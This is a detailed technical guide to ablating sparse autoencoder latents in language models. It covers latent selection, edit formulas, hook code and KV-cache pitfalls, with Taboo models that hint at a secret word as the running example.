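To estimate a latent's effect over many prompts, its activation should be multiplied by the gradient at each token before averaging. Averaging the two separately and then multiplying the averages can miss much of the effect, because a rarely active latent may fire only in the prompts where the model is sensitive to it. For 17 to 52 per cent of the latents examined, depending on the model, the part of the effect this missed was larger than the part it captured.

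Attribution estimates the effect of ablating a latent by linear extrapolation from the intact model, and this estimate can be wrong. If the readout is a probability already close to 1, its gradient is small, so a latent can score close to zero even when ablating it would have a large effect. Using a logit or log-probability helps. The gradient also misses backup components that respond only to a large change, because it is measured before the change.

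Latents need to be chosen by their effect on the language model's own output rather than on a probe's. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied three attribution methods to a small neural network trained to read sentiment from SAE latents in GPT-2 Small. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers also steered each latent and measured the change in the language model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The rankings correlated with the size of that change at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted its direction. Even when attribution methods agree, it is therefore still necessary to intervene on the latents and measure the effect.

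### What a latent does to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input latents, which detect patterns in the text, from output latents, which push the model toward particular tokens. They apply the logit lens to a latent's decoder direction and keep its top 20 tokens, $\ell_i$. If $T_i$ is the set of tokens that activate the latent most strongly, the input score is

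$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T_i \cap \ell_i|}{|T_i|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. With $r$ and $p$ the rank and probability of the best-placed token in $\ell_i$, and $|V|$ the vocabulary size,

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it eventually makes the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent at layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 makes the model write fluent sentences about hair.

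Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Layer 32 of 42, where Cywiński and colleagues read the secret words, is in that last third, so latents with high output scores should be fairly common there. Dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average steering score at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 9B model from 0.293 to 0.546, out of a maximum of 2.

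The output score has two limitations for choosing which latents to ablate. It measures the effect of amplifying a latent, so a latent that is off throughout the hints can score as high as one that drives them. It also counts only tokens the latent itself promotes. A latent at layer 32 might lead later layers to write "photos" and "selfies" without promoting "smile", and it would score poorly even though the hints depend on it.

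Wang and colleagues avoid the token list by measuring how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token:

$$\Delta C = -\log p^{\text{amplified}}_{\max} + \log p^{\text{normal}}_{\max}$$

Selecting latents with large changes in either direction improved steering by 52.5 per cent over the output score. But this method selects any latent that disturbs the next token, whatever its concept. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to judge latents on evidence about both their inputs and their effects. This beat the output score by 30.5 per cent on a measure that combines steering quality with the number of latents kept.

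These gains are all for steering. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for ablation in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They zeroed latents that fire on only one vocabulary item, which lowered the model's logit for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions across six models and three SAE families. With Llama Scope latents, however, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Ablating a single correctly chosen latent can therefore have little lasting effect, and how often this happens depends on the SAE.

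### Groups of latents that fire together

Instead of scoring latents one by one, Deng and colleagues look for groups that span layers. They ran short prompts through Gemma 2 2B with an SAE at every layer and built the groups in four steps:

1. At each layer, keep every latent that is among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
2. Link two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
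3. Delete latents that fire on more than 1 per cent of tokens in a large corpus, and any latent left without a link.
4. Treat each connected cluster as one group.

They then zeroed each group and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect. For a prompt about the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. With the China group zeroed, it gave "Madrid" 39 per cent and "Warsaw" 10 per cent, so it still predicted a capital, but of the wrong country.

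Ablating one group of latents while amplifying another could change the model's answer to a specific alternative. When the China group was ablated and the Nigeria group amplified, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. Such swaps succeeded 96 per cent of the time for countries, 75 per cent for words in a translation task, and 48 per cent for verbs in tasks such as forming the past tense. Attempts to switch to the verb "sink" sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", so the "sink" group may represent words beginning with "s".

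Swaps succeeded 83 per cent of the time when they used only the most influential latent for each country. One latent was therefore enough in most cases, though Deng and colleagues take the 13-point gap as evidence that concepts are spread over many latents. The groups for country facts were also more selective than the verb groups. Ablating the country groups left verb accuracy at 100 per cent, while ablating the verb groups cut accuracy on country facts to 73 per cent.

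The method is attractive for secret words because, when several layers write the same word, one group can include latents from all of them. But in a short prompt, latents can easily correlate above 0.9. Two latents that fire only on the token "China" will correlate almost perfectly even if one responds to the country and the other to the capital letter. The clustering is automatic, but Deng and colleagues picked the group for each concept by hand, partly by looking at what ablating it did. They tested the groups with a different prompt template but the same countries and words.

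### Keeping selection and test apart

If latents are chosen by their measured effect, reporting that same measurement overstates their true effect. Suppose 100 latents have no effect, and noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured effect will average about 0.25. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The standard remedy, described in *Valuing Winners* (2026), is to use one part of the data for selection and the other to estimate the effect. This removes the bias but leaves less data for each step. Cross-fitting partly makes up for this by swapping the two parts and averaging the results. If the two parts lead to different latents being selected, the average describes the selection procedure rather than one particular set of latents.

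Tiwari and colleagues derived their probe and both rankings from half of the statements and ablated latents on the other half. Ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and ablating the probe-only latents flipped 8.5 per cent. Ablating the shared latents still had the larger effect, but the gap was narrower than in their main results.

If the prompts are near-paraphrases, like the ten in the first Taboo study, a random half of them would be a very weak test of latents chosen on the other half. It would be better to choose the latents using direct requests for hints and test them on conversations with wrong guesses. If the experimenter also tunes the layer or the number of latents, some secret words should be held out. For example, the experimenter could tune the procedure on "gold" and "moon", then run it unchanged on "flag".

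Testing thousands of latents at once also turns up some that are associated with the label only by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits their expected share among the selected latents by using knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents with similar statistics but no link to the label. The method only controls false associations with the label, so a latent that passes may still have no effect when ablated.

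### An order of work

For one secret word, the experimenter can divide the prompts into three parts, for selecting, confirming and final testing, and proceed as follows:

1. **Contrast to shortlist.** On the selection prompts, compare the "smile" model's activations with those of other Taboo models giving hints. Keep a few hundred latents with the highest $D_i$. The list should be generous, because contrast can miss latents that matter, and attribution costs almost the same for 500 latents as for 50.
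2. **Attribution to rank.** On the same prompts, compute $\Delta m_i$ for the model's own hints, multiplying activation by gradient at each token before averaging. Subtract the attribution to hints for another word. Keep the 20 or so latents whose removal should hurt the "smile" hints most.
3. **Single ablations to confirm.** On the second part of the prompts, zero each latent alone while the model writes hints, and measure the guesser's success. With 100 replies per latent, this takes 2,000 replies for 20 latents. Testing the whole dictionary would take 1.6 million.

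A latent that passes the third step belongs in the final set, and one that fails may still belong there if its attribution was high. *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that single ablations often give false negatives when a concept is split over several latents, so the experimenter should test high-attribution latents that failed with a joint ablation before discarding them. The third part of the prompts should stay unused until the set is final.

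## Writing the edited activations back during generation

The SAE is separate from the language model, so zeroing a latent does not affect the model until the experimenter builds a new activation vector and replaces the original with it. The two common ways to build that vector differ in how they handle the reconstruction error $e$. The experimenter must also apply the edit during generation, when the model reuses stored results from earlier tokens.

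### The two edits

Let $S$ be the set of latents to ablate. The full-decode edit sets their activations to zero, decodes the remaining ones and uses the output as the new activation:

$$x_{\text{full}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(x)\, d_i = \hat{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) shifts or rescales selected latents in a speech-recognition model, then replaces the original activation with the decoded vector.

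The error-preserving edit adds $e$ back to the decoded vector. Since $e = x - \hat{x}$,

$$x_{\text{keep}} = x_{\text{full}} + e = \hat{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + x - \hat{x} = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The decoder bias and the contributions of all latents outside $S$ cancel, leaving the original activation minus the sum of each selected latent's activation times its decoder direction.

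Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, derive the same edit for SAEs trained on image models. They multiply a latent's activation by a factor $\gamma$ and add only the resulting change to the original vector:

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ leaves the activation unchanged, and setting $\gamma = 0$ gives zero ablation. Gu and colleagues avoid the full decode because it would mix the intended change with the SAE's errors, which can affect every dimension of the vector.

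The subtraction form also takes less compute, because it doesn't decode the other latents. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, the code can compute the activations of 20 selected latents and ignore the other 16,000. A TopK SAE still requires the pre-activations of all the latents, because it keeps only the k largest.

All the activations $f_i(x)$ should come from the unedited $x$, because subtracting one latent and encoding the result before subtracting the next gives a different vector. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses decoder directions of length one, so it multiplies each activation by the original length of the latent's decoder vector. Code that normalises the directions without rescaling the activations subtracts the wrong amount.

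### A worked example

Take a residual stream with three dimensions and an activation $x = (4, 1, 1)$. The first latent has direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and activation 3. The second has direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and activation 1. With no decoder bias, the reconstruction and its error are

$$\hat{x} = 3\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0), \qquad e = (0.4, 0.2, 1)$$

The table shows the effects of ablating the first latent and of projecting its direction out of the activation.

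| Edit | New activation | Component along the first direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Full decode | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 |
| Error-preserving | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Projection | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |

Neither latent writes to the third dimension, so the 1 there is entirely reconstruction error. The full decode deletes it, although it is unrelated to the ablated latent.

The original activation had a component of 4 along the ablated direction. The first latent contributed 3, the second contributed 0.6 because its direction overlaps with the first, and the error contributed 0.4. The error-preserving edit removes only the first latent's 3, leaving a component of 1. The 0.6 may belong to an unrelated concept, in which case removing it would be a side effect. The 0.4 is harder to interpret. It could be part of the same concept that the SAE failed to attribute to the first latent, or something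 else that happens to point the same way.

Projection removes everything along the direction, whatever its source. For a direction $\hat{v}$ of length one,

$$x_{\text{proj}} = x - (x \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied this formula to a direction associated with replies it classed as derailed. It projected the direction out at all 80 layers of the model, because later layers can write the component back after an edit at one layer. This eliminated most of the derailing, but not all of it. In one half of the test items, 14 replies stopped derailing, 2 started, and 9 still derailed. In the other half, 18 stopped, none started, and 5 still derailed.

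Projection tests whether the model depends on a latent's direction as a whole, rather than just on that latent's contribution, as ablation does. The two methods differ most at tokens where the latent is off. Ablation does nothing there, while projection still removes whatever the other latents and the reconstruction error contribute along the direction. Projection is therefore a useful follow-up when zeroing the "smile" latent leaves the hints as good as before. If projecting out its direction then ruins the hints while the text stays coherent, the component that ablation left behind probably encoded some information about the word.

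### Comparing one reconstruction with another

Hoang and colleagues use a third arrangement to measure what a single latent does to the logits of Gemma 2 2B. They run the model once with the unedited reconstruction in place of the original activation and once with the edited reconstruction. The effect of removing the latent is the difference

$$\Delta = \phi(x_{\text{full}}) - \phi(\hat{x})$$

where $\phi$ stands for the rest of the model, from the edited layer to the logits. Both runs lack $e$, so they differ only in whether the latent is there. Comparing $x_{\text{full}}$ with the unedited model would add the effect of losing $e$ to the effect of losing the latent.

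Suppose the guesser gives the secret word a probability of 0.55 when it reads the unedited model's hints, 0.35 when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and 0.30 after a full-decode ablation. The probability falls by 0.25 between the unedited model and the ablation, but 0.20 of that comes from replacing the activation with its reconstruction and only 0.05 from zeroing the latents.

The unedited reconstruction is the right baseline whenever the ablated run uses the full decode. An experimenter may have to use the full decode because the software can only insert the decoded vector, or may choose it to test what the latents can do without anything outside the dictionary. The baseline is of little use if the reconstruction has already brought the hints close to the floor, because an ablation then has almost nothing left to remove. The damage from the full decode varies, so the experimenter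 has to measure it.

Comparing the error-preserving edit with the unedited model is a more direct test of whether a Taboo model uses a latent. Hoang and colleagues make that edit when they ablate whole sets of latents and measure task accuracy. In the worked example, both comparisons involve the same change, $(-3, 0, 0)$, but this one starts from $x$ and the other from $\hat{x}$. The effects on the output can differ because the later layers are nonlinear.

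The subtracted vector is a poor predictor of the change in output. Zeroing a latent always moves the activation at the edited layer along the same line. Hoang and colleagues measured the resulting logit changes for 10,632 latents, pooled over three SAEs, that help determine a city's country and were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 moved the logits in a consistent direction across contexts. An experimenter therefore can't confirm that the code works by checking that the ablation lowers the logits of the tokens the latent seems to promote, and has to check the activations themselves.

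### The generation loop

Researchers usually make these edits with a hook, a function that the software calls each time a chosen layer finishes. The hook receives the layer's output and can return a replacement. In the pseudocode below, the SAE reads the output of layer $L$, and the hook makes the error-preserving edit.

```
S = latents to ablate
P = positions in the text to edit
L = layer whose output the SAE reads

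function hook(x, positions):
    for each t in positions:
        if t is in P:
            f = encode(x[t])            # from the unedited vector
            change = -(sum of f[i] * d[i] over i in S)
            x[t] = x[t] + change
            log t, f[i] for i in S, and the length of change
    return x

attach hook to the output of layer L
cache = empty

logits = model(prompt, cache)           # prompt pass: positions 1 to n
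t = n

repeat until the reply ends:
    token = choose from the logits at position t
    add token to the reply
    t = t + 1
    logits = model(token, cache)        # one new position, t

remove hook
```

The model first processes the whole prompt in one call, and the hook receives all $n$ positions together. After that, each call processes one new token, and the hook receives a single vector, which is always in the first row of the array, whatever the token's position in the text. If the code treats the row number as the position, it will edit the wrong tokens, or none, as soon as the reply begins. Padding causes a similar problem when the model processes prompts of different lengths together, since padding at the start of a prompt shifts all its rows.

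The logits at position $t$ determine the token at position $t+1$, so an edit must cover the last token of the prompt to affect the first token of the reply. If $P$ contains only reply tokens, the unedited model generates the first one.

SAELens is a library for training SAEs and running them inside a model. The ablation example in its *Usage Guide* sets one latent to zero at every position and leaves out the library's error term, so it makes a full-decode edit. Turning on the option `use_error_term` before attaching the SAE adds $e$ back. The guide's example for another library, nnsight, also makes a full-decode edit, zeroing the ten most active latents at each position and overwriting the layer's output with the decoded result. Someone who copies that example without noticing this may attribute the effect of losing $e$ to the latents.

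### What the key-value cache stores

The loop can process one token at a time because the model keeps a key-value cache. At each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every token. It compares each later token's query with these keys to set how much information that token takes from each value. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay valid as the text grows. Hugging Face's Transformers library therefore stores them layer by layer and reuses them in every later call, according to its *Caching* documentation. In an example from Raschka, the model continues the prompt "Time flies" with "fast". The next call processes only "fast", using the stored keys and values for "Time" and "flies", and adds the key and value for "fast" to the cache.

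Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, give the formula that shows what an edit does to the cache. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of position, the entries for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ are

$$k_{\ell,t} = W_K\, x_{\ell-1,t}, \qquad v_{\ell,t} = W_V\, x_{\ell-1,t}$$

Each layer computes its entries from the output of the layer below. If the hook edits the output of layer 32 at token $t$, the stored entries for that token change at layer 33 and every later layer. The entries at layers 1 to 32 stay the same because the model computed them before the edit.

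This limits what an edit at earlier tokens can do. Suppose the model infers "smile" at layer 20 by attending to the hints it has already given. For a new token, attention at layer 20 reads the same entries for those hints as it would without the edit. The "smile" latent can therefore fire at full strength at layer 32 of the new token, even if the hook zeroed it at every earlier token. From layer 33 upward, the new token reads edited entries, so it cannot copy the latent's contribution from earlier positions. Whether the hook should also edit the new token depends on the position set.

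### Entries stored before the edit

The hook doesn't change cache entries stored before the experimenter switched it on, so a Taboo model can still attend, at every layer, to the unedited entries for any hints it gave before then.

Editing text in a long context raises the same difficulty. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to make a model behave as if it had never read a certain passage. Once the model has processed the passage, it influences the stored entries of all later tokens. Li and colleagues report that deleting only the passage's own entries can fail completely. The exact solution is to keep the entries from before the passage and reprocess everything after it. For an ablation, that means rerunning the conversation from the first edited position with the hook on. This becomes slow over a long context. In Li and colleagues' tests, the time rose 17.6-fold as contexts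 grew from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Taboo conversations are short, so there is little reason not to rerun them.

Processing the prompt once and reusing the cache for every experimental condition saves time, but it is correct only if $P$ contains no prompt tokens. Each condition also needs its own copy of the cache, because the model adds entries to it during generation.

Yang and colleagues measured how outdated such reused entries can be by changing a passage in the middle of a context and comparing the stored values for the unchanged text after it with freshly computed ones. Their cosine similarity was only 0.68 to 0.75 near the change, but 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end. The small differences far away still mattered. When the researchers recomputed only the entries that had drifted most, three models produced the exact continuation 81 to 87 per cent of the time. Also recomputing a few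 distant blocks that received much attention raised this to 95 to 97 per cent. They edited text rather than latents, but their results suggest that even a nearly correct cache can change what a model writes.

Recomputing a token's stored entries at layer 33 from an activation without the latent's contribution doesn't solve the problem. The entries at layers 34 and above would still be wrong, because they were computed from a stream that had passed through layer 33 unedited.

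Some methods edit the cache deliberately. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) add steering vectors to the stored keys and values once, after the prompt pass. They avoid repeated edits because an ordinary activation edit affects later layers and later tokens, and repeating it at every step can compound the change until the text degrades. An ablation never subtracts more than the latent contributed at that token, which probably makes such degradation less likely. But its effects still accumulate, and switching the hook off halfway through a reply does not restore the model's original behavior, because the edited entries stay in the cache until the experimenter discards it.

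### Testing the code

Most mistakes in this procedure produce fluent text and no error message. The simplest test is to run the loop with no latents in $S$. With the error-preserving edit, the output should match the unedited model's. The full decode fails this test because it replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ even when there is nothing to ablate, so the test can also be used to find out which edit an unfamiliar library makes. Code that makes the error-preserving edit by subtracting the ablated latents' contributions returns $x$ exactly, but if it decodes and then adds $e$ back, rounding can change $x$ slightly, and at low numerical precision this may occasionally change a token.

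A hook that never runs also passes the empty-set test. This can happen in vLLM, a popular library for running models quickly, which records sequences of GPU operations as CUDA graphs and replays them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary PyTorch hooks run only in vLLM's eager mode, which executes operations one by one, and presents a plug-in that builds its edits into the graphs instead. A hook that runs but has no return statement also leaves the activation unchanged, according to *The Hook System*, part of the documentation for TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals. The experimenter should therefore also try an edit that is bound to change the logits, such as setting the whole activation to zero at one position, and confirm that they change.

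The log of edited positions should have exactly one entry for each position in $P$ and no others. It should also record the latents' activations. If a selected latent was off at a token, the edit there changed nothing, and without the activations this looks the same as ablating an active latent with no effect on the hints.

A few more tests take only minutes:

- Run the worked example through the editing function. Ablating the first latent must give (1, 1, 1).
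- Feed the model a fixed text and edit a single position $t$ where the latent is on. The logits before $t$ must stay the same, and so must the cache entries at layers 1 to $L$ for every token. The entries for $t$ at layer $L+1$ should change.
- Process the same fixed text in one pass and then token by token with the cache, editing the same positions. The logits should agree apart from rounding. This catches errors in counting positions.
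- After an ablated run, remove the hook, clear the cache and repeat the unedited run. In SAELens, an SAE that the user attaches with `add_sae` stays in the model until they reset it, and can end up in the baseline.
- Measure the SAE's reconstruction error on ordinary text before ablating anything. SAELens warns that the default way of loading a model in TransformerLens alters the activations, which can break an SAE trained on the raw ones.

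The cache can also change which token positions carry a hook's edits. Suppose the hook edits only the newest token in each call. With the cache on, the effects of each edit remain in the stored entries, so the edits accumulate over the reply. With the cache off, the model processes the whole text again in every call and the hook edits only the last token, so the earlier edits are lost.

One natural check can fail even when the code is correct. An experimenter might run the SAE's encoder on the edited activation and expect the ablated latent to be at zero. But zeroing a latent removes what its decoder writes, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) emphasises, and the encoder may still detect the concept in what is left. If $w_i$ is latent $i$'s encoder vector in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, its pre-activation after the error-preserving edit is

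$$f_i(x)\,\big(1 - w_i \cdot d_i\big)$$

The code should check that the edited activation minus the original equals $-\sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i$. Re-encoding the edited activation is a less reliable check because a latent can still be on after a correct edit. For example, if latent $i$ has a value of 10 and $w_i \cdot d_i = 0.8$, subtracting $10\,d_i$ lowers its pre-activation to 2, which is still above a JumpReLU threshold of 1.

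## Errors that come from decoding rather than from the ablation

Code that passes all these tests can still give a misleading result, because the SAE is an imperfect description of the model's activations. The hints can get worse even if the ablated latents had nothing to do with the secret word, or stay good because the SAE never captured the word. The experimenter can measure most of these faults before ablating anything.

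### Damage before any latent is removed

A full-decode edit discards the reconstruction error $e$ at every edited token. To measure the effect, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ without ablating anything and record how much the model's loss on ordinary text rises. A rise of $\delta$ multiplies the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, by $\exp(\delta)$.

He and colleagues measured a rise in loss of 0.162 for one of their larger SAEs, at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which raises perplexity by 18 per cent. Across the SAEs they compared, the rise was roughly 0.1 to 0.2 at layer 7 and 0.3 to 0.5 at layer 23 of 32, which is about as deep as the layer where Cywiński and colleagues read the secret words. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a rise of 0.863 for a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B, which more than doubles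 the perplexity. The models and test texts differ, so these figures don't show that one collection of SAEs is better than the other. But any of these rises could easily be larger than the effect of ablating a handful of latents.

Papers often report "loss recovered" instead, which makes the damage look smaller. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines it as

$$\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{patch}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

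where the three losses are for the intact model (clean), the model with the reconstruction inserted (patch), and the model with every activation replaced by the dataset average (abl). Suppose these are 2.5, 2.8 and 7. The SAE recovers 93 per cent of the loss, although perplexity has risen by 35 per cent. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a vector of zeros as the baseline in place of the average. If that gives a loss of 12, the same reconstruction scores 97 per cent. The plain rise in loss is easier to interpret.

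Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) report this damage in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, where they aimed to remove information about particular authors from language models. Inserting the full reconstruction made the models worse on text that the removal was not meant to affect, even before any latents were removed. The researchers therefore always subtract from the original activation.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error vector $e$ is predictable from the activation $x$, so it is not simply noise. They fitted a linear map $B$ from $x$ to $e$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in $e$, depending on the SAE. A linear probe for the squared length of $e$ explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length.

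Part of the explanation could have been that SAEs produce vectors that are too short, and Gemma Scope's reconstructions are indeed about 10 per cent shorter than the originals. But then the predicted error would point almost exactly along $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues think the SAEs are missing whole linear subspaces. They split the error accordingly:

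$$e = Bx + n$$

The linear part, $Bx$, probably contains concepts the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. The nonlinear part, $n$, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across SAEs of different widths but equal sparsity. Adding either part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. A wider SAE should therefore do less damage, but if the trend continues, some damage will remain at any width. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so a wider dictionary may not help much at a particular troublesome token.

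O'Neill and colleagues reduced the linear part of the error in a different way, by training SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs and left less error that was linearly predictable. Apparently, some of the missing structure could be learned, but the latents in a general-purpose dictionary had been used for other things. An SAE trained on word-game conversations might do better on Taboo models for the same reason, although medicine is a much broader subject than one secret word.

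### A concept in the reconstruction error

The error-preserving edit avoids this damage, but any part of the concept in $e$ stays in the model. Suppose the activation has a component of 5 along the direction the model uses for "smile", and the selected latents account for 3 while the other 2 are in $e$. The edit removes the 3 and leaves the 2.

| Run | Component left |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5 |
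| Unedited reconstruction | 3 |
| Full decode, latents ablated | 0 |
| Error-preserving edit, latents ablated | 2 |

An experimenter who ran only the full decode would see the hints collapse and conclude that the latents represented the whole word. If they ran only the error-preserving edit, the hints might survive, and they might look for more "smile" latents that don't exist.

Zehavi and colleagues argue that SAE training encourages this kind of omission. They treat an activation as a sum of components, one per concept, and call a component's average squared length its energy, $E_j$. If an SAE captures a share $C_j$ of each concept's energy, its reconstruction loss is

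$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j)$$

Capturing more of a concept therefore lowers the training loss in proportion to that concept's energy. If the background has 329 times the energy of the target, capturing one more percentage point of the background lowers the loss 3.29 times as much as capturing all of the target.

The figure of 329 comes from activations near the end of a Qwen model. Zehavi and colleagues found the three directions in which the background activations varied most, removed them from the activations for the target authors, and compared the energy in the target's three largest remaining directions with the background's. This is bound to favour the background somewhat, because it removes the largest shared directions only from the target activations. They report that the gap was still far larger than for a random split of the same data and acknowledge that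 what remained was not purely about the target.

The formula also assumes that the components average to zero and are uncorrelated. That is doubtful for a secret word, which the model represents alongside the photos and selfies it mentions as hints. Zehavi and colleagues call their argument "a stylized account" of the incentive and do not claim that an SAE can never learn a low-energy concept.

The sparsity penalty, which the argument leaves out, is a second reason a weak concept can go missing. In Gemma Scope's training loss, every active latent adds $\lambda$. If a latent's direction has length one and doesn't overlap with the others, switching it on at activation $a$ reduces the squared error by $a^2$. Training therefore favours leaving it off wherever $a^2 < \lambda$, even if the concept is present and later layers use it. A word like "smile", whose latent fires strongly, is less at risk.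 The nine Taboo words whose latents never reached the top five may be more at risk.

To test whether the hints depend on something in $e$, one can ablate the latents and also remove the error's component along a concept direction $\hat{v}$ of length one:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i - (e \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In the example, this removes the remaining 2 and keeps the rest of $e$. The direction $\hat{v}$ shouldn't come from the SAE, since the point is to find what the SAE missed. The average difference between the "smile" model's activations and those of other Taboo models would be a reasonable choice. Removing the error's component along another word's direction serves as a control. If the hints are ruined only when the "smile" direction is removed, part of the word was probably in the error.

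The split found by Engels and colleagues allows another test. After a full-decode ablation, the experimenter can add back either $Bx$ or $n$ and see whether the guesser recovers. Recovery with $Bx$ would suggest that a better dictionary could learn the concept.

One could also train a better dictionary. SCALPEL, an SAE from Zehavi and colleagues, has an extra training term that trains latents to respond similarly to paraphrases of the same target and differently to background text. Its edits were more selective than those of standard SAEs on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. But this training pushes a concept into a small set of dedicated latents, so removing the word by ablating them would be weak evidence that the model's own representation was equally compact.

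### The first token

Gemma models receive a special marker at the start of each text, and the activation there is unlike those at other positions. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the activation and its reconstruction at the marker, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including the marker in the average lowered the explained variance of a released Gemma Scope SAE from 0.863 to −3.5.

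One token can do this because explained variance pools squared errors over all tokens. In the version that *SharedSAE* uses,

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The first token's vector is so long that it dominates both sums. A wrong direction alone would not give −3.5, however. A reconstruction of the right length with a cosine of 0.44 has a squared error of $2(1 - 0.44) = 1.12$ times the squared length of $x$, which would put the explained variance at about −0.12. The reconstruction was probably also far too long.

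SAEs have little chance to learn this vector if their training data excluded it. He et al. excluded the markers for the start and end of a text, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) excludes the start marker and padding in its work on Gemma 2 2B. Other early tokens tend to be easier. Lieberum et al. found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens better than later ones, so Engels et al. used only tokens after the 200th in each text.

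A full decode at all positions puts a badly wrong vector at the first token, and the error can affect the whole reply because every later token can attend to that position. The typical sign is text that is incoherent even with no latents ablated but becomes coherent once the code skips the first position. Published loss figures may also depend heavily on whether the researchers replaced the first token's activation, which is another reason for caution in comparing the Llama and Gemma results.

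The error-preserving edit has a milder version of the problem. It leaves the first token's activation unchanged if none of the selected latents fires there. But an encoder that was not trained on first-token activations can give a selected latent a huge spurious activation, and the edit would then subtract a huge multiple of that latent's decoder direction.

Leaving special tokens out of the position set and out of every average fixes this. The markers between chat turns are worth checking too, particularly if the SAE was trained on ordinary web text. Noël also recommends asserting the expected explained variance in the code, so that a run stops on a wrong value such as −3.5, which is easy to spot only if the code prints it.

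### An SAE trained on a different model

Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs mainly on the base Gemma 2 models, and some on the instruction-tuned 9B model. A Taboo model was trained further on its secret word, so its activations may contain something that no public SAE was trained on. Two studies measured how well SAEs transfer from a base model to its chat version by replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions and measuring the rise in loss.

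| SAE | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, layer 15 | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| Gemma Scope, on Gemma 2 2B | 0.863 | 0.886 |

He and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama on about 4,000 conversations and found no significant deterioration at any layer except the last. They warn that the chat model's lower figure doesn't mean the SAE suits it better, because predicting chat text may be more robust to small disturbances. The Gemma comparison is easier to interpret, because *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* used the same web text for both models. The damage was only about 3 per cent larger in the chat model.

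Both results are reassuring about general chat training, but they are weak evidence about a Taboo model, since an SAE could miss the one thing that fine-tuning added and still have an excellent average loss. Fine-tuning may have added a representation of "smile" as the secret, or of the rule against saying it, and an SAE trained on the base model may have no latent for either. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have added the word itself, because the base model already represents what a smile is.

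The experimenter can check this by running the Taboo model and the original model on the same text. Since every activation equals its reconstruction plus its error, the difference between the two models splits exactly:

$$x_{\text{Taboo}} - x_{\text{orig}} = (\hat{x}_{\text{Taboo}} - \hat{x}_{\text{orig}}) + (e_{\text{Taboo}} - e_{\text{orig}})$$

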